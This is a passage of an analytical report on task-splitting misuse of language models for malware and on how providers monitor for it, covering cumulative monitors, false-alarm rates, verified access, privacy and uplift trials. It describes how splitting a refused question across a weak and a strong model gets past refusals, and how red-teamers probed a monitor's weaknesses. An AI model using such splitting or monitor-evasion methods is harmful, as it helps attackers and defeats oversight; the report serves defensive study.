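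If the score passes a threshold, the provider can refuse the current request, have a person review the account, restrict what the account can do, or ban it. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of Anthropic's practice, thresholds trigger automated actions and reviews, and people decide the edge cases. A restriction can also apply to a single tool. *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that Anthropic found before a launch that its computer-use tool could help people produce spam, so it added the option to disable that tool for accounts with signs of misuse.

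### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain request. The request is weak evidence, because it raises the probability that its sender is malicious only from 0.01% to about 0.02%. If someone sends *k* such requests, and each is independent evidence, the probability becomes

2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 9,999)

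| Requests | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |

Together, ten requests that each reveal almost nothing raise the probability that the user is malicious by a factor of nearly a thousand. About ten of every eleven users with this record would still be innocent, so the record could justify a closer look but hardly a ban.

Independence is a strong assumption. Anyone who asks for a function that reads weather data will probably also want one that cleans it, whatever they plan to do with the results, so the second request adds little evidence. If ten requests provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability would be 0.3% instead of 9%.

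Dependence between requests can also make the evidence stronger. Each of ten functions might be common in legitimate software, while hardly any legitimate program needs all ten. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is 10,000 times more likely than a legitimate one to request the full combination. The probability that someone who requests it is malicious would then be about 50%. A monitor that only adds up separate scores would miss this, so a good monitor has to assess how the functions might fit together.

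### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the others. It will flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flagged account in 100 will be malicious. At ten minutes per account, reviewing them all would take almost 1,700 hours.

If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of innocent accounts and still caught 90% of the malicious ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of the flagged accounts would then be malicious, and reviewers could check them all in about 32 hours. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold is hard, though, because a stricter threshold usually makes the monitor miss more malicious accounts.

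A monitor's actual false-alarm rate may also differ from the rate it was set for. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) deals with a different problem, in which groups of accounts try to copy a model by asking it many questions. Its detectors had a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rates ranged from 0.7% to 11.6%. At 11.6%, the provider in the example would get about 116,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

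### Keeping the most suspicious messages

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a user's history helps reveal split tasks. They wanted questions that a weak model could not answer and a safe model would refuse, because otherwise an attacker has little reason to split them. They generated thousands of candidate questions and kept 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

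A weak open-weight model divided each question into parts, put them to a stronger model and combined the answers. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% right, mostly because it refused to answer. Splitting the questions raised this to 51%, although some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice. Splitting helped less with the cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

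The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A guard model that judged the parts one at a time reached 0.60. Further training on parts produced by the same method raised its AUC to 0.76.

They then had the monitor keep each user's most suspicious messages, up to 30 from a history of up to 400, and a model judged them together. The trained guard model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The history therefore helped most when the model was capable enough to recognise a pattern in it.

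False alarms remained a serious problem. When the monitor with a memory caught 90% of the harmful cases, between 81% and 87% of its alarms were false. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, which would normally mean the share of innocent users flagged, but they equal one minus the precision. Ordinary traffic might be easier to judge, because the harmless messages in this test also came from questions about hazardous subjects, but malicious users are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test.

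### Keeping a list of what someone has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposed a monitor that keeps a list instead of messages. The researchers first tested nine models on two harmful tasks, delivering each in three ways. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items they were looking for. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. At least two models showed no meaningful increase, but the average fits the safeguard explanation.

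For the monitor, experts divide each known type of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a model reads the replies the user received and marks which components they contain. In the weather example, a session that produced Read would be recorded as 1000, and one that produced Average as 0010. The user's inventory combines the records *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ of all *m* sessions:

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₘ

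The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component counts if it appeared in any session. Combining the two sessions gives 1010. Another request for Average or a conversation about cooking doesn't change the inventory. The monitor flags the user once the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack, with the threshold set by the provider. A reviewer can then see which components led to the flag.

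This monitor ignores what people say about their purpose. That helps against the false claims of permission that were common in the Talos logs. But it also ignores true claims, so someone hired to test a company's security would fill the inventory the same way a criminal would.

Isak and Dressman compared their monitor with two others on 336 scenarios. The precision for Magnet is calculated from their other figures.

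| Monitor | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Keeps the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Both monitors with a memory caught far more attacks than the one without, and the difference between the two was small. If half the scenarios were attacks, as the researchers' description of a balanced set suggests, Magnet caught about five more than the other monitor with a memory.

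The high precision also depends on that balance. Under the same assumption, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless scenarios. If 100 of a million accounts were malicious, Magnet would raise roughly 36,000 false alarms and 75 correct ones at that rate. The real rate could be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks and may have looked more suspicious than ordinary use.

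It could also be higher because components stay in the inventory permanently. A web developer will eventually ask for login forms and code that sends email, and a customer of several years will have accumulated many more components than a new one. A provider could delete old entries, but then it might miss a project that someone carried out slowly. The method also recognises only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and the tests assumed that each person used a single account.

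### Linking different accounts

Some people use several accounts, like the Korean-language cluster that OpenAI described. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this problem. An ordinary monitor first scores each request together with the conversation around it. The system then turns the text into a vector *e*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the centres *c*₁, …, *c*_M of existing groups of similar requests. It finds the group *j* with the largest value of

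⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩

which measures how similar the two vectors are. If even the largest value is too low, the request starts a new group. Comparing a request with the centre of each group is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. When a request looks suspicious, or when a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This happens rarely, so about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay.

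The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system detected 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor detected 75% while affecting a similar share of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system had to interrupt 4.3% of the harmless conversations to detect 85% of the attacks, while the ordinary monitor would have had to interrupt 9% to detect as many.

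This is an improvement, but 4.3% of a million harmless conversations is still 43,000. Harmful conversations may also be much rarer in practice than one in 100, and the researchers report that the advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic is very large.

For two months, six people with full access to the system also tried to defeat it. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response to these weaknesses. They also found that the system caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse versions of the same prompt across sessions and accounts. They still conclude that this kind of monitoring does not solve the problem.

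### Does the alarm come in time?

If a provider detects a split task only after the last part is complete, it has prevented nothing, unless it can connect the user with later harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore measured when monitors raise the alarm. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, some of which show a harmful task divided into several requests within one conversation. In each of these split-task transcripts, they marked the period from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the final goal. An alarm counted as well timed only if it came within this period.

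In the main results, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks and raised false alarms on at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. But they raised the first alarm at the right time in only 14% to 50% of the harmful transcripts. One monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the split tasks but raised its first alarm at the right time in 17%.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, which matters less if the aim is to stop malware, because an early alarm can still prevent harm. The monitor often reacted to the user's message just before the agent's first harmful reply, and the strict measure counted this as a mistake. When the researchers allowed alarms up to four messages early, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they examined. However, early alarms often concerned preparatory steps, where people with legitimate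 projects are hardest to tell apart from attackers.

The monitors also flagged many transcripts in which the agent refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent refused at the point where it had originally begun to do harm. With most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A provider might want to know who made a harmful request even if the model refused it, but reviewing these alarms leaves less time for cases where the model complied.

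These results warrant some caution because one model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated all the tools. Language models also decided where harm began in the split tasks, and when two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them.

### Verified access for security professionals

Even with a perfect record of someone's requests, a provider may not be able to tell whether they have permission. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos finds it hard to see how developers can support legitimate security research while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

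One option is to verify users in advance. OpenAI offered three levels of access with GPT-5.5. Ordinary users could get help with tasks such as reviewing and repairing code. Verified defenders could also analyse malware with fewer unnecessary refusals. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was meant for authorised offensive testing and had stronger verification and account controls. The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers factors including an applicant's identity, intended use and potential to strengthen cybersecurity. Approved users can reduce refusals for particular requests.

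A threshold on single requests can't distinguish two people who send the same request, but a provider that knows something else about them can answer them differently. This knowledge can also reduce false alarms, since the provider can expect a verified tester to request security tools and look instead for activity that doesn't fit the approved work.

Limiting the strongest functions to verified users can exclude people with legitimate uses for them. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass checks that include government identification and, according to OpenAI, must also have a paid plan and a hardware security key. Students, volunteers who maintain free software and researchers in countries with poor access to such services may find these conditions hard to meet. Some people who report security flaws also have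 good reasons to stay anonymous.

Verification doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A criminal could steal a verified account, which helps explain the security key, or a verified professional could misuse their own. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but a provider often can't confirm this for each request. Limits on the strongest functions also do little about building blocks common in ordinary software, because ordinary users can still request them.

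### The privacy objection

Cumulative monitoring requires a provider to store users' requests and search them for suspicious patterns. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem. People tell language models about their health, work and legal troubles. Conversations stored to detect malware could expose all of this if someone stole them or a government demanded them for another purpose. Innocent people might also avoid asking legitimate security questions for fear of the consequences.

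Providers already scan messages automatically, and a monitor that also considers earlier messages extends this practice. But a provider can check a single message and then discard it, whereas cumulative monitoring works better the longer the provider keeps a record of earlier messages. Linking accounts goes further, because the system compares each person's messages with those of strangers.

A stronger reply is that a monitor needn't keep the messages. A Magnet inventory could be a few dozen ones and zeros, with nothing about a user's health or legal troubles. But a model would still have to read every session to produce it, and a record that someone has collected four of the five components of an attack is also sensitive, especially if it is wrong. Reviewers would also find it hard to clear an innocent person without seeing the original conversation.

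Providers can reduce the intrusion by letting people read conversations only after an alarm, deleting records after a fixed time and giving flagged users a way to appeal. Each measure weakens detection or takes staff time. How serious the objection is depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

In the earlier example, about 100 innocent people would come under suspicion at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and 10,000 at a rate of 1%. Suspecting 10,000 innocent people to get 90 correct alarms would be hard to defend, unless the only consequence for most of them was another automatic check.

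### What a provider cannot see

A provider can't see what someone does with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model on their own computer, so better monitoring can't detect that work. If only three of the ten requests in the first example reached a provider, the provider would estimate the probability of malice at about 0.08% instead of 9%.

Providers could recover some of the missing evidence by sharing threat information. Public reports like those from OpenAI and Anthropic already let other companies look for similar behaviour. Sharing details about suspicious accounts directly could reveal more, but it would also spread private information and mistakes. Someone wrongly flagged by one company might lose access to several services and struggle to find out why. Competing companies may also hesitate to reveal how their monitors work or how often people misuse their products. Sharing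 would not help with open-weight models.

Defences on the victim's side don't depend on who wrote the code or which model they used. Security software can watch what a program does, so it can detect malware whose code is new. Organisations can also install security updates quickly, limit what each account can reach and keep backups that an intruder can't alter. IT Brew gives the example of sending all traffic for unused internal network addresses to one place. Nobody has an ordinary reason to scan those addresses, so a scan probably deserves investigation. This largely avoids the problem of finding rare attackers among many innocent users.

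These measures require money and skilled labour, which the victims have to provide. Biasini points out that defenders must search huge amounts of data for unusual activity, while an attacker needs only one way in. AI can help with the search, but analysing that much data with a language model is expensive. He expects defenders to spend the near future catching up with what attackers already do with AI.

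## How should an assessment of misuse risk take this into account?

Monitoring and verified access make work harder for legitimate users, and better defences cost potential victims money. How much of this is justified depends on how much a model helps people cause harm. Developers, governments and outside researchers try to measure that, but their tests can easily give misleading results when an attacker can split the task.

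### Two opposite errors

An assessor who only asks for a whole program in one prompt will tend to underestimate the risk. A model that refuses to write the program, or tries and fails, might still write the parts, as GPT-3 did in Botacin's experiment.

The opposite error is to count every part the model writes as a success, because someone still has to choose the parts, join them, test the result and get it running on a victim's computer.

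Suppose a harmful program needs ten functions. A model refuses every request for the whole program, accepts 97% of requests for single functions and writes 80% of the accepted ones correctly. An assessor who tests only requests for the whole program will record a success rate of 0%, and one who tests the functions separately will record 78%. Someone who requests each function once and combines them without testing will get ten working functions about 8% of the time. If each of the nine connections between the functions has a 95% chance of being right, the finished program will work about 5% of the time. But someone who can test the functions, request the faulty ones again and repair the connections will nearly always succeed.

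All these figures describe the same model. An assessor can't estimate the risk from any of them without first deciding what kind of attacker to consider.

### What an assessment has to specify

| What to specify | For example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's skill | Can program but has never written malware | Readers apply an expert's result to beginners |
| Who divides the task | The attacker, the assessor or an agent | The model gets credit for the assessor's plan |
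| The budget | Attempts, hours, money and tokens | A low limit hides what a patient attacker could do |
| The active safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring and level of access | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| The end-to-end test | The program does its whole job on a defended test system | Parts count as wholes |
| The comparison | Similar people with the same time but no model | The model gets credit for what people could do anyway |

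The number of attempts allowed can change a result greatly. If an attack works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). That figure is relevant for someone testing code on their own computer, but it is too high for someone whose first failed attempt would alert the victim.

Safeguards can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document released with the model, reports results on tasks that involve writing small programs to demonstrate a security flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for defenders. A claim about what Astra can do is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the access level.

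Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 63% of 60 questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused or only partly answered many of them. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper limit, because Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, but anyone who saw only the 63% could conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

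To tell whether splitting a task helps because the parts are easier to write or because they get past safeguards, an assessor can give a model the same task whole and in parts, with and without safeguards. Developers can run this test on internal versions trained not to refuse. Outside researchers often have no such version, but they can use a harmless program of similar size and difficulty instead.

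### Whose skill does the test measure?

A security expert who tests a model will often divide the task sensibly, define the interfaces and notice wrong answers, perhaps without thinking of this as help. The result measures what an expert can do with the model. Suppose an expert succeeds 80% of the time without the model and 90% with it, while a novice succeeds 2% of the time without it and 6% with it. A test in which the expert supplies the plan will show 90%, which is 15 times the novice's success rate with the model. That figure also exaggerates the expert's uplift, which is only ten percentage points. Botacin's experiment had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift for either kind of user.

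The same problem affects written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, yet people often use the scores to predict how useful a model will be to novices. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

OpenAI tried to remove the expert's contribution when it tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system. Its experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. This is a good way to test what a model can do without expert guidance.

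The test still relied on some expertise. Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. A novice might have believed that the first attack was enough. The test also did not show how much an expert and the model could achieve together, because the experts had to hold back their own ideas.

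### What have controlled trials of cyberattacks found?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without a model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial from researchers at RAND, a research organisation. The participants were novices and people with technical skills. Half of the participants could use leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

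The trial contained three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack on a test system. The researchers found no clear uplift in completing whole chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. When a task is so hard that both groups score close to zero, a trial can hardly detect a difference between them.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence of greater uplift for novices. Their caution is justified because results from small groups vary a lot. If two groups of 40 people had the same true success rate of 30%, chance alone could easily produce a 15-point difference between their results.

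The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some of the basic skills or motivation they needed to continue. A test that records only complete attacks would miss this effect, which could matter to someone who has months rather than a day to work.

The trial tested models with their safeguards in place. Half the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further requests to get an answer. The uplift from the same models without safeguards could have been larger.

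Data from a security competition, however, suggest that skilled users benefit most. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot, and less-skilled teams did worse. This agrees with Talos's view that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. But the company did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. In addition, the RAND participants used chatbots, which may suit beginners better than agents that they have to direct. It seems too early to say whether novices or experts gain more.

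### How quickly does a trial go out of date?

The RAND team later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using two models that were publicly available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process stopped responding. Participants in the trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

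The trial's results were therefore already out of date as a guide to current risk when RAND published them in May 2026. They remain useful evidence about people using the chatbots of 2025. The main change seems to be that the agent divided up the task, while people using chatbots had to do that themselves.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but no novices took part in the second study. The people who ran it knew the challenges well and could tell when the agent was stuck. Nobody defended the test systems either, and the researchers want future tests to include active defenders.

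They also noticed that one model took advantage of progress a different model had already made on the same target. Testers need to reset the system between attempts, or a later attempt can look better than it is. Real attackers could benefit from the same effect, since a weaker model might finish what a stronger one had started.

### More steps, but no more finished work

Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial in a biology laboratory. Although biology differs from programming, the trial shows how people can get further through the steps of a task without completing it more often. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from mid-2025 without safety classifiers.

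The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal, so these figures are no evidence that the models made people less successful.

The group with models, however, had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 separate steps that the researchers recorded within the tasks. In the cell culture task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

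The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, but it is also compatible with more than doubling the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the main measure had produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The trial is best read as evidence against a very large benefit for novices from the models of that time, not as proof that the models had no effect.

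The trial was also less likely to detect an effect than planned. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even the main measure was not a full end-to-end test. The researchers had divided the work into tasks, supplied the laboratory and excluded obtaining materials. Participants did not have to combine their results into one continuous project. Both groups received the same list of tasks, so the trial couldn't measure whether a model would have helped them divide the work themselves. A complete project would have been harder for everyone, but the models might also have helped more.

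Tests done entirely on a computer can show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without. Writing malware resembles these tests more than laboratory work does, because a person can write and test a program entirely on a computer. The small effect in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence about malware. The warning about counting steps applies to both laboratory work and malware.

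### Twenty-two steps out of 32

AISI tests whether models can carry out complete attacks by themselves in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. It finished the whole attack in only three of ten attempts. If those three attempts included all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack.

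Researchers can use the average number of steps completed to track progress in models that never finish an attack, but they need the number of complete attacks to know whether a model can take over the network by itself. Even if it can't, a person could continue from where the model got stuck, so a model that reliably completes half the steps might still save a skilled attacker a lot of time.

A small change in the reliability of each step can cause a large change in the number of complete attacks. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the attempt. Raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% then doubles the chance of finishing all 32 steps, from 30% to 60%.

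This is close to what AISI found a month later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. The improvement may be real, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If both versions had a true completion rate of 45%, their results would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in three of ten attempts.

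When a model fails early in an attack, the test can also leave its ability in later stages unknown. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part, so the test showed little about its skill with that equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts. An assessor who wants to know about a later stage should also test the model starting from that stage.

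The results also depend on the scoring and the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones to score progress, so an attempt could earn credit for several milestones and still count as a failed attack. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expects that a larger budget would have improved the results. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it set a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

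Even a complete run through The Last Ones covers only part of a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on other networks, some with defences. The systems completed a considerable share of the tasks, but their results varied widely between attempts, they struggled with long chains of actions, and they left warning signs that a defender could notice. An assessment should therefore not treat success in an undefended range as success against a well-defended organisation.

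### What could the attacker do without the model?

A comparison group shows what people can do without AI, but real attackers have more options than most trials can offer. They can buy malware, copy public code or ask somebody for help. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that participants could not get outside help, which made the experiment better controlled but less realistic. Trials are also unlikely to give participants money to spend on criminal forums.

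HP described this market in its March 2026 threat report. According to ITPro's *DIY hackers are turning to ‘flat-pack’ malware components to speed up attacks*, HP found unrelated groups building attacks from the same ready-made components. The groups changed the bait and the final malware but reused the scripts and installers in between. HP calls this flat-pack malware, after furniture that the buyer assembles at home.

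As quoted by Digital Reviews, HP says the attackers "likely" bought these components on criminal forums; ITPro leaves out the "likely" and writes that they usually did. HP could observe the same code in several attacks, but apparently inferred how the attackers had obtained it. Its report covers the last quarter of 2025 (MSSP Alert, *Attackers Relying More on AI, Inexpensive Components in Campaigns, HP Says*) and uses data from millions of devices that run HP's security software (Mitchell, 2026, *HP warns of AI-fuelled 'flat-pack' cyberattacks surge*). The report is good evidence that attackers reuse components, but HP's customers may not be typical, and it can't establish what share of all malware comes from this market.

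For an attacker, a component that has already worked in other attacks has an advantage over a newly generated function that may be wrong, because the seller or an earlier user has done much of the testing. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, expects the market for malware as a service to continue growing and lowering the barriers to entry. Some attackers barely need malware. In early 2026, HP Wolf Security (2026) found criminals misusing two legitimate programs that companies use for remote technical support.

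Public code is another alternative. The GTG-1002 group, for example, relied mainly on open-source tools. A model adds less for someone who can find suitable code and make it work, but it may add more for someone who can't adapt the code they find.

If an attacker can already run an open-weight model that writes the same functions, a new closed model adds little. But comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large overall change. If each of five successive models raises an attacker's success rate by 10% over the one before, the total increase is 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). An assessment should therefore compare people who use the new model both with people who use no AI and with people who use the best model already available to them.

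### Do AI-written parts matter if similar ones are for sale?

One view is that language models add little to what attackers can already do. Attackers could already get working components cheaply, and AI-written code is often mediocre. Alex Holland, a threat researcher at HP, told ITPro that attackers use AI to work faster and with less effort, not to improve quality. Unit 42 searched its customers' computers and found only 12 AI-linked malware files, which weakly supports this view.

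The opposing view is that speed, adaptation and scale matter even if the code does nothing new. Holland himself says these basic attacks "still work". Security products may also come to recognize a bought component that many groups use, while a model can write a new version for each attack. This made Botacin's variants harder to detect for the first few days. Ian Pratt, HP's head of security for personal systems, argues that detection can't keep up when attackers can repackage malware in minutes. HP has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an alternative to detection, but the concern is reasonable.

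How much speed matters depends on how much of the attacker's time goes into writing code. If coding takes a share *f* of the total time and a model makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a model makes coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the attacker's other work, such as finding victims, maintaining servers and collecting money. The attacker could then complete about 1.2 times as many attacks in the same time if coding is 20% of the work, and about 3.6 times as many if it is 80%.

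There is little good evidence about these shares for real attackers. In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures also include only people who finished, and those who finished with AI may have differed from those who finished without it.

Both views can be right about different kinds of risk. AI-written parts may do little to increase the damage a capable criminal can do in one attack, but still allow more attacks or bring in people who would otherwise have given up. An assessment that reports only whether the task succeeded will miss the time and money saved. Reporting success, time and cost separately would let readers decide which change matters for the threat that concerns them.

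### How OpenAI's thresholds treat a split task

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which includes the levels High and Critical, to decide what safeguards a model needs. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September it named Astra its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

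Both conditions concern what the model can do by itself. OpenAI's biology levels also depend on who is using it. High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The cyber definition of Critical doesn't cover helping an expert who divides the task and supplies the plan. A model that writes every part a skilled attacker requests could therefore fall short of Critical because it can't complete an attack alone.

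OpenAI's tests for High have also become outdated quickly. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired two of them because recent models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model attacks a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Such challenges usually test isolated skills, so a high score doesn't mean a model can carry out a whole attack.

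The system card's discussion of safeguards addresses split tasks more directly. OpenAI recognises there that someone can do harm through a series of requests it would allow one by one, and that the person may spread them over several conversations, accounts, products or tools. It therefore assesses risk at the level of an operation or campaign, and considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires, for both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups. This approach is close to what an assessment of split tasks needs, since it includes the person's contribution and benefits such as speed.

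The risk from split tasks is easier to recognise than to measure. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a substantial improvement against people who try to obtain something forbidden, but it is little evidence about people who request only permitted functions, because the model is supposed to answer those requests. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors can use and made Astra refuse most dual-use requests. To measure the effect of safeguards on split tasks, a tester would have to try to complete a whole harmful project through ordinary accounts and record how far the project got before the safeguards intervened.

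Outside tests of Astra also show how much a verdict depends on the target. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successes against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts saw it break into a well-protected browser and operating system after they gave it the source code, up to 64 subagents and many hours. Irregular tested different targets under different conditions, so the two results are compatible, but someone who read only one of them could get a very different idea of the risk.
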